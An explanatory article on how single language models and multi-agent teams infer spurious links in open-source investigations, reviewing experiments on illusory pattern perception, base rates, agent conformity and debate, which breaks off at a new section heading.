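# When Groups of Language Model Agents Find Patterns That Are Not There

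## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to find a pattern that is not there?

Apophenia is seeing a meaningful connection between unrelated things. The word comes from psychiatry, but people make this error in everyday life. A gambler sees a streak in fair dice, or an investigator sees a plot in two dates that happen to coincide. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make the same error when they read large amounts of material and report who has ties to whom. Developers now often run these models as agents, which work on a task over several steps and use tools such as web search. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task and read one another's output. One use for such teams is open-source analysis, which means drawing conclusions from public material such as news, company records, images and social media. It is an open question whether a team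 confidently reports coincidences as findings more often than a single model does, or than several models that never see each other's work.

### Apophenia and hallucination

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the term "apophenia" in a 1958 book on the onset of schizophrenia. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* translates his definition as an "unmotivated seeing of connections" that comes with a feeling of "abnormal meaningfulness". Conrad described a first phase of tense expectation, like an actor's stage fright. According to *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, a second phase may follow, in which the meaning arrives as a revelation and the tension lifts.

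Psychologists have since widened the word "apophenia" to cover healthy people. In *The neuromodulator of exploration*, DeYoung (2013) treats it as a trait that varies across the general population and connects it with a tendency to notice which things vary together. That tendency is useful, but it may also lead people to read too much into coincidence and noise.

Only part of this carries over to a language model. We need not assume that a model has a feeling of revelation. Researchers can compare a model's rating of how strong a relation is with the strength the evidence supports. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, define illusory pattern perception as perceived strength minus supported strength. If two people attended the same conference along with 5,000 others, the evidence for a personal tie is close to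 nil, so a rating of "probable associates" gives a clearly positive score. In an investigation, this error produces a spurious link, a reported connection between people, events or organisations that is due to chance, repetition or error.

Hallucination is different from illusory pattern perception. A model hallucinates when it produces a statement that is false or has no support, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. Illusory pattern perception, as Mai and colleagues stress, concerns the relation between statements, each of which may be accurate. For example, an agent might correctly report that two companies registered at the same address in the same week, but wrongly conclude that one person controls both, when the address belongs to a registration agent with thousands of clients. Psychiatry has a close parallel in Kurt Schneider's "delusional perception", where the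 senses work correctly but the interpretation is wrong. *Understanding delusions* gives the example of a patient who sees a real dark cloud and takes it as proof that he will die the next day.

People make such links without machines, too. In February 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna read out six names that the Justice Department had blacked out in its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Khanna alleged no specific crime, but he presented the redactions as protecting "wealthy, powerful" people. CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files* reports that four of the names appeared in a single document, a list of 20 names with redacted photographs. The department had hidden the names, but it denied the connection Khanna had drawn, saying that some of the men were random people whom the FBI had picked years earlier for a lineup.

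In practice, the two faults are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three commercial tools up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok and checked the answers sentence by sentence. They found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers, but few invented names or numbers. The tools had mostly added interpretations that the documents did not support, or presented someone's opinion as fact. The sample is small, one person did the coding, and the tools date from mid-2025, so the rate means little now. The type of error matters more, because a fact-checker who confirms only names and dates will miss it.

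### How an agent team works on open sources

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes the usual agent as a loop in which the model writes a reasoning step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it has an answer or meets a stopping condition. Suppose a newsroom asks a team of five such agents who is behind a group of small companies that keep winning port contracts.

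The trouble can start when the question asks who does something, which assumes that somebody does. An agent that answers "nobody" then looks as if it has failed.

Next, some of the agents collect material from company registers, news archives and court records. The volume can be very large. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a single agent that The New York Times ran over about three million pages of the Epstein release. Reporters asked it for profiles of named people, including who else appeared alongside them, and for the network around a name. The release also contained old pages under new reference numbers, so a system that doesn't recognise copies can count one page that appears four times as four documents. Some public material is also fake. Palmieri and colleagues recount an experiment in which ten professional threat hunters judged machine-written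 false reports genuine about as often as authentic ones.

Another agent then extracts names, dates and events, and has to decide which mentions refer to the same person. The ship-monitoring design in *Natural Language Input, Semantic Track Representation, and LLM Inference* (2026) uses a language model to check this before merging two records. If a J. Silva in Lisbon and a J. Silva in Santos are wrongly merged, the combined record shows one man with business on two continents and the ties of both men. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a US study of counterterrorism databases, warned well before language models that a false merger makes whole clusters of information about a person wrong.

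Once the agents have the names, they propose links. This step can involve a lot of inference, as in *LLM Latent Edge Measurement* (2026), a system for investors. Its "filing agents" read companies' annual reports and may identify a phrase such as "our largest customer" as a particular firm. They must then mark the link as not explicit, cap their confidence and keep the original wording. Its "knowledge agents" read no documents and vote based on what the model learned in training. The system pools the votes, but all the agents run on the same underlying model, so their agreement may come from a shared misconception rather than separate evidence.

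Systems can also find false patterns because they tend to fill in gaps. *TACTIC-KG* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) studies systems that turn reports on cyberattacks into graphs, with people, programs and events as points and relations as lines. It uses the term "over-completion" for lines that a system adds to join up the graph without support in the text. Graphs that human annotators draw from the same kind of report often stay in several separate pieces because the evidence does not connect them.

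The agents then read each other's proposals and object or agree. An objection can remove a spurious link, but repetition can make the link look better supported than it is. For example, agent B repeats a link that agent A proposed, agent C finds it in two places, and the team counts one source as two. To notice this, C needs the claim's provenance, the record of where it first came from and which agents passed it on.

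Bouchiha and Blanc built a team of four agents, partly to stop errors from passing from one step to the next. One extracts relations, one assigns types, a verifier labels each relation as supported or not, and a curator assembles the graph. On reports annotated by people, this team of small models extracted relations more accurately than larger single models did, so a team does not necessarily do worse. But the verifier's instructions contain a difficulty that every team faces. The verifier may accept a relation that follows from "context or domain knowledge", yet it must use no outside knowledge and must reject whatever is merely plausible. Spurious links can get through when it mistakes a plausible relation for one that follows from context or domain knowledge. This kind of verifier also checks only whether a text supports a link, so it accepts false links when the text itself is wrong.

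Finally, one agent writes the report, and it tends to leave out hedges. Hagar and colleagues saw a senator's opinion about TikTok turn into an undisputed statement. In the port case, "the two firms may share an owner" becomes "the two firms, which share an owner". If the team stores its findings, the next inquiry starts from the unhedged claim.

### Why chance links abound

Even a careful team can report mostly false links when it checks many pairs and few of them are really linked. Among *n* names there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 200 names make 19,900 pairs. Suppose that 20 of these pairs have a real link, that the team detects 90% of them, and that 1% of the unlinked pairs look linked by chance. The team then reports 18 true links and about 199 false ones (1% of 19,880), so about 8% of its reports are right.

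A false-alarm rate of 1% is easy to reach because agents can compare two people on many points, such as an address, a school, a former employer, a travel date or a phone number. If ten such points each match by accident in one unlinked pair out of a thousand, independently of one another, then about 1% of unlinked pairs will match on at least one. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers*, following the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, states the general principle that with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen. If a surprise is an event with a one-in-a-million chance, the United States alone can expect close to 100,000 surprises a year.

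The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of pairs with a real link, which here is one in 995. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the team would report about 20 false links and 18 true ones, so slightly under half of its reports would be right. It would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% for nine in ten reports to be right. The problem gets worse with more names, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of names, while the number of real links usually does not. With 2,000 names and 200 real links, the original error rates produce 180 true links and nearly 20,000 false ones.

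Chance links can also look clustered. One busy registration address can connect dozens of strangers, and on a chart those links resemble a network.

Discussion among agents improves the 217 reports if it removes a larger share of the false links than of the true ones. An exchange that removed nine in ten of the false links and kept all the true ones would raise the share of correct reports from 8% to nearly half. If the agents bring no new evidence and only grow more certain, the share stays at 8% and the reader gets a more confident report. The National Research Council pointed out that commercial fraud detection copes better with false alarms because a bank can usually clear one up by contacting the client. An investigator who suspects a hidden tie seldom has such an easy way to check. The council expected false leads from fully automatic searches for terrorists to exhaust any reasonable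 budget for following them up.

### The opposite error

A team that reports nothing avoids every false link but also misses every real one. Missing real links may be the worse failure if the question concerns a planned attack or a fraud in progress. Most methods report a link only when the evidence for it exceeds some threshold, and raising that threshold excludes more real links along with the false ones.

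Nguyen and colleagues measured this on a related task, detecting duplicate pages in the Epstein release. Their method gives each pair of pages a similarity score. Precision is the share of reported matches that are real, and recall is the share of real matches that the method reports.

| Threshold for a match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (strict) | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.92 (the one in use) | 0.28 | 0.86 |
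| 0.80 (loose) | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The figures rest on one person's labels for 400 pairs, and they concern pages rather than people. Still, no setting was both precise and complete. The newsroom chose the middle one because it wanted to remove as many repeats as possible and see what was new. But a sample query from the system leaves out pages flagged as duplicates, so a false match can hide a page that held something new. The National Research Council similarly noted that bad record linkage both casts suspicion on innocent people and lets terrorists go unnoticed.

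Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a team needs a better way to tell real links from accidental ones, such as another document, a check on who owns the address, or a statistical test of how often such a match arises by chance.

### Three separate claims

The worry about agent teams combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

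One possibility is that single models over-connect, judging relations to be stronger than the evidence supports. Experimenters can test this on one model at a time, and Mai and colleagues report that models often over-connected more than human participants did.

Another claim is that interaction makes agents report more spurious links. Five agents may report more than one agent because they search more pairs, which would happen even if they never communicated. To show that interaction is the cause, an experimenter has to compare agents that read each other's output with the same number of agents working separately on the same material. Interaction could reduce errors if agents that over-connect correct one another. It might also lead agents with sound individual judgement to a false conclusion if they count one source five times.

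The last claim is that written rules for weighing evidence, or a separate verifier, can reduce the number of spurious links. A fair test must also count the real links that agents miss, because a rule that makes them report fewer links of any kind will always appear to work if only false links are counted.

There is little direct evidence on any of this from open-source analysis. Of the studies Palmieri and colleagues surveyed, more than twenty name hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it from end to end in an open-source system. That study reported a rate of 4% on a private, curated dataset. Even a low hallucination rate is weak evidence that a system avoids spurious links, because such links can join two accurate statements. Most of what researchers know about interaction and procedure comes from other tasks, such as quiz questions for groups of models and exercises with human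 analysts.

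## Do single language models infer links that the evidence does not support?

When a model works alone, its spurious links come from its own reading of the material rather than from other agents. In experiments, most models released up to the end of 2025 rated the links suggested by coincidences as stronger than people did. They also lowered those ratings sharply when a fact contradicted the link. Models also tend to favour whichever group they have read more about, but this is harder to call a mistake.

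### Three tasks from psychology

The most direct evidence comes from Mai and colleagues, who gave nine models three tasks that psychologists had designed for people. They ran each task 100 times on each model and recruited 100 people per task for comparison.

One task describes two communities of animals in 39 short statements, such as a raccoon volunteering to plant trees or a skunk stealing a berry. The larger community has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so 69% of the acts are good in both. The participant picks a community to draw a teammate from. Another task does the same with news about two companies, one with 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements and the other with 8 and 4. The participant buys shares in one company.

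In the remaining task, the participant is a character in two stories. In one, the participant notices a jump in emails between their boss and a coworker, and the next day the boss denies them a promotion. In the other, the families of three rival builders check into the same bed and breakfast, all three firms later raise their prices, and the participant's shares in one of them rise. The participant rates to what extent the events may be connected, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal").

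The experimenters could not directly observe how strong a link seemed to a model or a person, so they used proxies for perceived minus supported strength. For the two choices, the proxy is one half minus the share of answers that pick the smaller group. For the stories, it is the average rating minus 4, which the scale labels "uncertain".

| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Average link rating (1–7) |
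|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.46 | 0.40 | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.21 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.17 | 0.48 | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.11 | 0.66 | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.17 | 0.23 | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 0.15 | 0.31 | 5.37 |

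On average, the models scored higher than people on the communities (0.35 against 0.04), the companies (0.19 against 0.10) and the stories (1.37 against 0.34). But the models varied a lot. Gemma preferred the smaller company, and DeepSeek rated the stories as less connected than people did. A hundred answers from one model show how consistently that model behaves, but they are repeated draws from one system, unlike the answers of a hundred people. Nine models are also a small sample.

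Telling the models to think step by step helped somewhat. The gap between models and people shrank from 31 percentage points to 20 on the communities and from 9 to 6 on the companies. The average rating of the stories fell from 24% above the human average to 11% above it.

### Is it a mistake to prefer the larger group?

The score for the two choices assumes that equal proportions give no reason to choose one group over the other. Costello and Watts (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, had already rejected that assumption for people, because the statements are only a sample and the question is about the whole group. If a feature is absent from a sample of 2 items and also from a sample of 20, both samples show a rate of zero, but the sample of 20 is much better evidence that the feature is rare.

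A Bayesian reasoner, who starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence, takes this into account. If every underlying rate seemed equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), the best estimate after *K* good acts in *N* is (*K* + 1)/(*N* + 2), as if the reasoner had already seen one good act and one bad one. Those two imaginary acts move the estimate towards one half more when the sample is small. The estimate is 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger community and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller. Costello and Watts analysed the same counts of acts, because both papers draw on a classic experiment from 1976.

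The difference is only about one percentage point, but someone choosing the group with the better odds should still pick the larger one every time. A model that chooses the larger community in 85% of its answers might estimate a tiny difference or a huge one, and we can't tell which from its choices alone. The 1976 experiment is more informative because it also collected estimates. Participants put the rate of good behaviour at 66% in the larger group and 56% in the smaller, a far wider gap than the formula gives. Costello and Watts explain the excess by random forgetting, which shrinks the sample a person reasons from. That explanation fits a language model less well, since all 39 statements are still in its prompt when it answers.

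Mai and colleagues ran a control that partly meets the objection. They gave the larger group a slightly worse record than the smaller one. In the community task, the larger group had 16 good acts and 8 bad, and the smaller had 9 and 4. In the company task, the counts were 14 and 8 against 8 and 4. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would prefer the smaller group in both tasks, because its expected share of good acts is higher (0.667 against 0.654 for the communities, and 0.643 against 0.625 for the companies). The four models in this control still favoured the larger group in seven of eight comparisons, which a uniform prior cannot justify. GPT-5.2, for example, picked the smaller community 31% of the time and the smaller company 41% of the time.

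People behave in a similar way. Bott (2020), in *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference*, cites experiments in which participants judged the larger group more favourably even though the smaller one had the better record. The article *Pseudocontingencies* attributes such judgements to a simple rule that links whatever is frequent with whatever else is frequent. If most statements concern Group A and most acts are good, the rule links Group A with good acts. Bott shows that this inference can be sound for someone who knows only the totals, because most of the ways to fill in the table from those totals agree with it. The models were given every statement, so they did not need to guess from totals.

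However, a stronger prior weakens this answer. A reasoner who is fairly sure that most groups are mixed will add more than two imaginary acts, half good and half bad. With more than about five imaginary acts for the communities, or eight for the companies, the larger group again comes out ahead despite its worse record. With ten, the estimates for the communities are 0.618 for the larger group and 0.609 for the smaller. Adding ten imaginary acts amounts to the reasonable belief that nearly all groups behave well between 20% and 80% of the time.

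This defence works only if the prior is centred near one half. A model that expects animals in a story to behave well 80% of the time should lean towards the smaller group, because a smaller sample moves it less from that expectation. The experiment did not measure what the models expected. A stricter control would help. If only 13 of the larger community's 26 acts were good, no prior centred on one half could favour it over a group with 9 good acts in 13.

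Other controls show that the amount of text matters. When both groups had equal numbers of statements and equally good records, six of eight results fell between 40% and 60%. When the amounts were about equal but the records differed, the models preferred the group with the better record in seven of eight comparisons, so they can use proportions. In an investigation, the same habit might lead models to favour the suspects with the most press coverage, but this is a guess because the tasks tested whom the models liked, not whom they suspected.

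### Suspicious timing

The ratings of the two stories most closely resemble open-source analysis. Each fact in the stories is true and the timing suggests a connection, but no document states one. Similarly, an agent might find that a port official and a contractor's director stayed at the same hotel a week before a tender, and have to decide how strongly to word the link.

The models' explanations suggest how they reached high ratings. When the researchers sorted the reasoning of three of the smaller models into types, 24% to 33% of it relied on closeness in time. Llama and Gemma inferred a close relationship and influence from a large number of emails about as often. An analyst of phone or travel records could easily make either inference.

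It is less clear that 4 is the right neutral value. A person can be "uncertain" about something with a 20% chance or a 70% chance. Suppose that coworkers are behind one refused promotion in twenty, and that a burst of emails is five times as likely when they are. The chance that this coworker was involved is then about 21%, which suggests a rating of 2 or 3. If coworkers are behind one refusal in three, the same burst of emails raises the chance to about 71%, and a 5 is fair. The story gives neither the base rate nor the ratio. In the other story, three competitors meet and then all raise their prices, which is what price-fixing would look like from outside. The question also asks only whether the events "may be" connected.

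Most models gave higher ratings for a link than people did, but the human ratings do not establish the right value. People also averaged above 4, and they may be too suspicious or not suspicious enough.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using a task with a clearer answer. The researchers wrote 1,000 medical scenarios in which patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment, and asked three models to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The data support a rating of 0, but GPT-4o mini averaged 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, while Gemini answered 0 in about a fifth of cases. Ratings were no lower for invented drugs and diseases, so medical knowledge does not explain them. The models are old, and the researchers warn that a model may avoid the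 ends of a scale. The study also had no human comparison group.

Mai and colleagues used another control that avoids the midpoint problem. They rewrote the stories so that the order of events counted against a link, with the promotion decision coming before the emails and the price decisions before the hotel visits. In another version, records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee and that the owners had agreed on prices during their stay.

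| Model | Evidence against a link | Suggestive timing only | Direct evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

The sharp drop shows that these models don't give high ratings to everything they read. They can also use the order of events to reject a link, which is encouraging for any system that checks dates. But three of the four models rated suggestive timing much closer to direct evidence than to contrary evidence. GPT-5.2's rating for suggestive timing was 83% of the way from its rating for contrary evidence to its rating for direct evidence. Whatever the correct rating for the original stories may be, someone who saw only GPT-5.2's ratings would have trouble telling a coincidence from a link supported by records.

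In this control, the contrary fact was already in the prompt. An agent working on the port case would have to find the minutes showing that the committee chose the contractor before the hotel stay. The experiment does not show whether a model that already believes in a link would look for them, and such minutes may not be public.

The result held when eight stories were added to the original two. The same four models' average ratings ranged from 4.54 for Qwen to 6.17 for GPT-5.2. But the new stories closely resemble the promotion story. In each, someone involved in a decision is in contact with an interested outsider shortly beforehand, and the decision usually goes against the reader. None includes a plain coincidence, such as two strangers who went to the same school, so they cannot be used to measure how often models connect unrelated facts.

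### Can the ratings be brought down?

The models gave lower ratings after a short instruction to list other explanations, weigh the evidence for and against, and avoid overconfidence. Llama's average for the original stories fell from 5.94 to 4.90, Gemma's from 5.12 to 3.80, and DeepSeek's from 4.14 to 3.44.

The researchers then examined how the instruction had changed these three models internally. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of content. With the instruction, features related to weighing evidence became more active, and those related to details of the story became less active. An instruction of similar length about reading carefully did not produce the same shift.

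Next they left out the instruction and added the ten largest of these changes directly to the model's activity while it wrote its answer. Llama's rating fell to 4.48, Gemma's to 4.04 and DeepSeek's to 3.80. Adjusting ten random features also lowered Llama's rating, to 5.31. On the communities, random features had about two thirds of the effect of the chosen ones, so the chosen features explain only part of the change there. Making the changes five times larger made about a third of Llama's answers unusable.

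The published results for both methods cover the original tasks but not the versions with direct evidence of a link. A model that has learned to weigh evidence should still give those versions a rating near 7. Without those results, it is unclear whether the methods also suppress real links.

### Connecting facts across documents

An archive is much harder to handle than a story of a few sentences, and in an early test on longer material, models missed links that the evidence hinted at rather than inferring unsupported ones. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models on exercises for training intelligence analysts. Each exercise has 41 to 111 reports, with a plot hidden among irrelevant ones. The models mostly summarised what they read. In one exercise, the reports contain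 hints that a ship called the Holland Queen carries a dangerous cargo, but none of the versions tested inferred this. Adding a memory that grouped related reports helped most with the largest set but did not produce the missing inferences.

A small side experiment in the same paper gives more reason to worry about spurious links. Given short descriptions of two people, a model guessed that they were connected because their names were similar. Yousuf and colleagues counted this guess in the model's favour because they were looking for imaginative reasoning. It may well be a good guess in a training exercise full of aliases, but in a company register with thousands of people named Silva, guessing this way would produce many false links. The behaviour was also unstable, since the model no longer made the connection when two more people were added to the prompt.

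These results are now mostly of historical interest. According to the paper, first trials with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, went substantially better.

Newer models can propose explanations from scattered facts. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 988 cases from research papers, company filings, accident reports and accounts of computer failures. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models what might be worth investigating. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and its ranking agreed closely with that of human experts. Answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above hypotheses taken from the original documents. When the judge scored each answer separately, the hypotheses from the documents ranked first.

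This ranking provides little evidence about false links. The judge considered whether the facts supported a hypothesis, but in the analytical fields it also rewarded covering many different directions. The cases come from documents that offered an explanation or hypothesis, so a model never had to recognise that some odd facts were unrelated. A long list of possibilities is useful at the start of an investigation if someone tests them before treating them as findings.

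Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are also newer than any model in the experiments on illusory pattern perception. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI introduced in December 2025, and no comparable test of a later model appears to have been published. The results for OpenAI's models show no consistent trend to extrapolate. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the preference for the larger company nearly disappeared, but the average rating of the ambiguous stories rose from 4.44 to 6.24.

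## Does discussion among agents correct errors or spread them?

Discussion does both, and in many experiments the two effects nearly cancel out. Suppose one agent in the port case links two companies because they share an address. Another agent may notice that the address belongs to a firm that registers companies, and the team drops the link. But it may also happen that three agents repeat the link until the one that doubted it gives in. The outcome depends largely on whether some agent starts with the right answer and whether the others can recognize it. On quiz questions, taking the most common of the agents' separate answers usually works about as well as letting them talk.

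### Giving way to a majority

Conformity means changing an answer because others gave a different one, not because of new evidence. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth. When everyone else in the room, all of them Asch's helpers, named the same wrong line, participants gave the same answer about 32% of the time.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, ran a similar experiment on four small open-weight models, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven sets. Each model answered alone, read one-line messages from six invented peers, and answered again. The peers either all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split, with three giving the right answer and the other three each giving a different wrong one.

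| | Split peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% (peers all wrong) |
| Wrong answers that became right | 32.7% | 51.5% (peers all right) |

Unanimous wrong peers did 47 percentage points more harm than split peers, while unanimous right peers did only 19 points more good. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. However, the right answer already leads in the split condition, with three votes when no other answer has more than one. This makes the harm from unanimous wrong peers look larger and the benefit from unanimous right peers smaller. In the unanimous conditions alone, the figures are 63% for harm and 52% for benefit. The researchers add that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons.

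The models also differed greatly in how often they followed their peers. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed unanimous peers. It abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when the peers were right. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were only 18.4% and 5.0%.

Conformity can also turn different mistakes into the same mistake. When a model started with a wrong answer and all six peers agreed on a different wrong answer, it switched to theirs 56.8% of the time. Five agents with different hunches about the port contracts could therefore end up sharing one, and a reader might take their agreement for corroboration. The models' stated confidence did not rise when they followed a unanimous group, so a change of answer doesn't show that the group persuaded them.

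In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found much less conformity. They tested twelve open-weight models on nine tasks, with seven scripted peers that all gave the same wrong answer. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly alone. On average, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The six models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone switched 10.4% of the time, well below the 32% that Asch found in people.

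Three models appear in both experiments, and their results are hard to reconcile. In Qu and colleagues' test, unanimous wrong peers overturned 79.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers and nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's. In Soffer and colleagues' test, neither model conformed more than 16.9% of the time. One possible reason is that Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation and asked it to reconsider, while Soffer and colleagues presented the question afresh with the peers' answers. The question sets also differed. A conformity rate from one experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model will conform in a working team.

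Difficulty had a more consistent effect, with models generally conforming more on harder tasks. Soffer and colleagues ranked the tasks for each model by how badly the other eleven models did on them. The average rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.48, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. Conforming more on hard tasks is partly sensible, because someone who is unsure has more reason to treat other people's answers as evidence, but it goes wrong when the others have no better information.

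Having one dissenter also helped the models less than it helps people. In Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer. Among the twelve models, average conformity stayed about the same (13.3% without a dissenter and 14.1% with one). The largest models conformed slightly less with each added dissenter, but the smaller ones mostly kept following the wrong answer until it was close to losing its majority.

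When the prompt described the wrong majority as AI assistants and the lone dissenter as a human, models followed the majority 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when no human dissented. This small difference suggests that a single analyst who objects to a link may not be able to stop several agents from accepting it. Asking the models to reason before answering halved average conformity in the basic test, to 6.7%.

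### Conformity or second thoughts?

An agent may change its answer just because it was asked again. To distinguish this from conformity, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on 1,048 of them. On nearly all of these, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting from its own first answer each time: alone, after seeing the other agents' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

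In 37% of the 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Without this control, an experimenter could mistake many such changes for conformity. Hao and colleagues use the term "strict conformity" only when an agent kept its answer while reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases where the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone.

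Agents working alone change their answers for two reasons. First, a model can answer the same question differently each time. On 198 hard science questions, two identical calls to GPT-4o gave different answers 22.4% of the time. Second, the request itself can prompt a change. When the researchers showed the model a fixed earlier answer, it changed that answer 8.8% of the time if told to answer again and 16.7% if told to reconsider.

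The figure for strict conformity probably still includes some instability. An agent that wavers between two answers may happen to keep its first one when reconsidering alone and switch when it sees its peers' answers. Repeating the solo condition several times would catch more of these cases.

In the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 agents moved from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 moved from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 swapped one wrong answer for another. Discussion corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. When at least one peer had the right answer, agents with a wrong answer switched to the right one 33% of the time, while agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. These rates adjust for how many peers supported the agent's original answer.

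Qu and colleagues found the opposite, but in a different situation. Their peers were invented and unanimous, while Hao and colleagues used real answers to questions on which the agents disagreed. Real peers often could not help. Among agents that were wrong and stayed wrong when reconsidering alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer and only 11% faced a majority that had it.

In a further test, the researchers controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when none were right. One right peer raised it only to 14.0%, but two raised it to 61.2% and three to 89.2%.

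Reading peers' reasoning did not reliably move agents towards the right answer either. Of the 487 agents that changed their answer only after reading it, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. The researchers also tested a single peer defending a wrong answer, on questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it was given alone and 87.0% of the time when it came with a plausible but wrong explanation. Two newer models were more resistant, but the explanation still raised adoption from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Spurious links usually come with a plausible explanation too, for example that two people stayed at the same hotel a week before a tender.

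The exchange did not improve the group's majority vote, which was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions whether agents read their peers' reasoning or reconsidered alone. Individual agents did slightly better on the disputed questions with the exchange, answering 45.9% correctly compared with 42.2% when they reconsidered alone. The exchange used 57% more text.

### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

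In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A vote then usually decides the group's answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, using five agents and seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy when every agent reads all the others' answers.

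| | One agent | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

Debate did better than a single agent in three of the four comparisons, but voting without discussion did better than debate. For Qwen, the gap between voting and debate comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, both methods scored about 73%.

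Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale. A martingale is a quantity that changes at random, but whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. For example, a gambler's money in a fair game rises and falls, but the expected gain from the next bet is always zero.

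In the model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. It gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it reads, including itself, that chose that answer. If the right answer has weight *a* out of a total *A*, and *c* of the *n* answers it reads are right, its new belief in the right answer is

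(*a* + *c*) / (*A* + *n*).

The theorem requires the agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does, for example, when identical agents all read one another. The expected number of right answers is then *n* × *a*/*A*. Substituting this for *c* gives an expected new belief of *a*/*A*, the same as before.

In one example, three agents must decide whether two companies have a common owner, and the right answer is no. Each agent starts with weight 2 on "no link" and weight 1 on "link", so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. After one round, there are four possibilities.

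| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.333 |

The average new belief, weighted by these probabilities, is again 0.667. Some discussions make the agents nearly sure of the truth and others lead them away from it, but on average the agents are no more likely to be right than before.

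In this example, the three agents' majority vote becomes slightly less accurate, falling from 74.1% before the discussion to 72.4% after one round. All three have read the same answers, so an unlucky first round misleads them all at once.

### When debate can beat a vote

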